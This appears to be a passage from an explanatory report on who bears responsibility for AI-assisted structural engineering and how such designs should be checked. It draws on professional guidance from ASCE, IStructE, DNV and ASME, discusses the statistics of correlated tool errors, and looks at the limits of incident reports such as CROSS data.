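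Professional bodies agree that responsibility stays with engineers. ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that the civil engineer must remain responsible for planning, design and public safety, and that AI cannot be held accountable. HPAC's *ACEC Research* (2026) reports that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work whether or not they use AI. These statements fit the licensing principle that the engineer who approves a design is professionally responsible for it, though they are not laws. How much financial liability falls on the engineer's firm or the software supplier depends on the contracts and the jurisdiction.

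### Professional advice

Guidance on how to check AI-assisted work is mostly voluntary. The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) states that its AI guidelines are not mandates and do not establish any part of the standard of care, which is the level of skill a client can legally expect. NCSEA's *Generative artificial intelligence program* offers American structural engineering firms a sample AI policy to adapt. ASCE's policy statement assigns responsibility but contains no technical tests.

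Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers gives more detailed advice. Its *Calculation models* (Lockhart, 2026) sets out one framework for checking hand calculations, finite-element analysis and automated design. Signatories to the accompanying *Calculation model design and check certificate* certify that the designer has self-checked the work and the technical manager has reviewed it. The check also covers whether the data are complete and the methods suitable. A separate companion to *Calculation models*, on language models, advises that a qualified human engineer should check any issued work and accept responsibility for it. For the more demanding categories of check on British road structures, it also advises the checker not to use the designer's language model, or any tool built on the same one, because both could have the same blind spots.

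The companion's claim that language models cannot calculate reliably is dated. It relies partly on an answer GPT-4 gave in June 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The advice about shared blind spots does not depend on the models' skill at arithmetic, and it also applies to surrogates trained on the same simulations.

IStructE also advises firms to have a senior engineer review AI-produced designs, let staff report safety concerns, track which projects an unsafe tool may have affected, and plan when to retire each tool. For example, firms may need to retire software that designs to the first generation of the Eurocodes, Europe's structural standards, when the second generation takes effect.

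DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, has two relevant recommended practices. One covers machine-learning applications, including their robustness and human oversight. The other, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), covers whole systems that contain AI. Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, explains that the 2023 practice sets requirements for the assurance process, in which a firm links each claim about a system to evidence and stated assumptions. These requirements normally bind a firm only if a contract or regulator adopts them. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* adds that this practice gives no legal advice on compliance.

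DNV (2026) argues that checking an AI system once is not enough, because its model, data and operating conditions change. Test results for one version of a design tool therefore do not automatically apply to the next. The developer should repeat the held-out tests after each retraining, and the engineer should record which version produced each design.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has published standards for validating computer models, but its *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026) lists none specifically for machine learning. ASME does have a subcommittee on the subject, according to its *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*. Under its standard for medical devices, the evidence for a model should match how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. By the same principle, a surrogate that sets the final thickness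 of a turbine tower needs much stronger evidence than one that helps an architect compare early sketches.

### Ordinary code checks or extra site checks

One argument for relying on ordinary checks is that a beam's strength does not depend on who or what chose its size. If a qualified engineer confirms that the finished design meets the code, the design offers the protection that the code provides. Site hazards also threaten conventional designs. Seattle's basin amplifies shaking under every tower in the city, and a rule aimed only at learned tools would not change the conventionally designed ones. Extra studies also cost money and might discourage firms from using tools that reduce human error.

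*Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) argues that AI systems used in safety-critical settings need substantially stronger evidence of robustness and reliability. Another argument for extra checks on structures is that optimisation removes spare strength that might have resisted an unlisted load. A third is that a widely used tool can repeat one mistake in many buildings. If 1,000 engineers each produce one design and each have an independent 1% chance of making a certain error, about ten designs will contain it. If they all use one tool that has a 1% chance of containing the error, the expected number is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

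The need for an extra check depends on where the learned model's output enters the approval. If the tool only proposes beam sizes, and an engineer calculates the loads and strengths by conventional methods, an ordinary code check tests the tool's output directly. Any extra site study should then depend on the site and on how little reserve the design has. If the model supplies the ground motion or wind pressure, the code check uses that load as an input, so passing the check is no evidence that the load is right. The case for an extra check is then much stronger.

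A controlled comparison could largely settle the dispute. Engineers would produce conventional and learned designs for the same sites, with equal budgets and under the same code. Checkers who did not know which designs were which would test them against site-specific loads. If 10% of conventional designs and 20% of learned ones failed, about 200 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If clearly more of the learned designs failed, that would justify extra checks for them. If the failure rates were equal, high rates would support better site checks for all designs, while low rates would favour keeping the ordinary procedure.

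*Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* (2026), a paper on underground engineering, recommends blind challenges in which models predict measurements their developers have not seen. Similar challenges on instrumented buildings would test the predicted loads and responses as well as the designs.

### What incident reports can show

Failures of real structures would be more direct evidence, but existing reports are hard to use for this purpose. The Institution of Structural Engineers reviewed more than 900 reports to CROSS, a confidential service for structural safety concerns. *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) reports that 43% involved digital processes. Calculation errors accounted for 22% of all reports, errors in digital building models for 13% and incorrect monitoring for 8%. These figures show that conventional digital work also needs checking,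 but the published breakdown has no category for learned tools, so we cannot tell whether one contributed to any of these problems.

Better reporting could reveal how a tool fails and warn its other users. Firms would have to record the tool, its version and any changes engineers made to its output. Otherwise, an investigator could find an undersized column without learning where its size came from. Reports of errors found during checking would be especially useful, because such errors should be much more common than collapses and would be reported before anyone was hurt.

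Failure reports alone cannot give a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how many designs each tool produced. *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* suggests borrowing standardised failure reports from aviation and nuclear power, but warns that statistics from large fleets of similar components do not transfer to its field. Most buildings are also one of a kind. Wind turbines are a partial exception because operators run many of the same model.

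A lack of incidents would also be weak evidence of safety for many years. Suppose a tool designed 200 towers in one city, all with a flaw that matters only in an earthquake with a return period of 500 years. The chance that no such earthquake occurs in the first five years is about 99%, so the flaw would almost certainly cause no incidents in that time.
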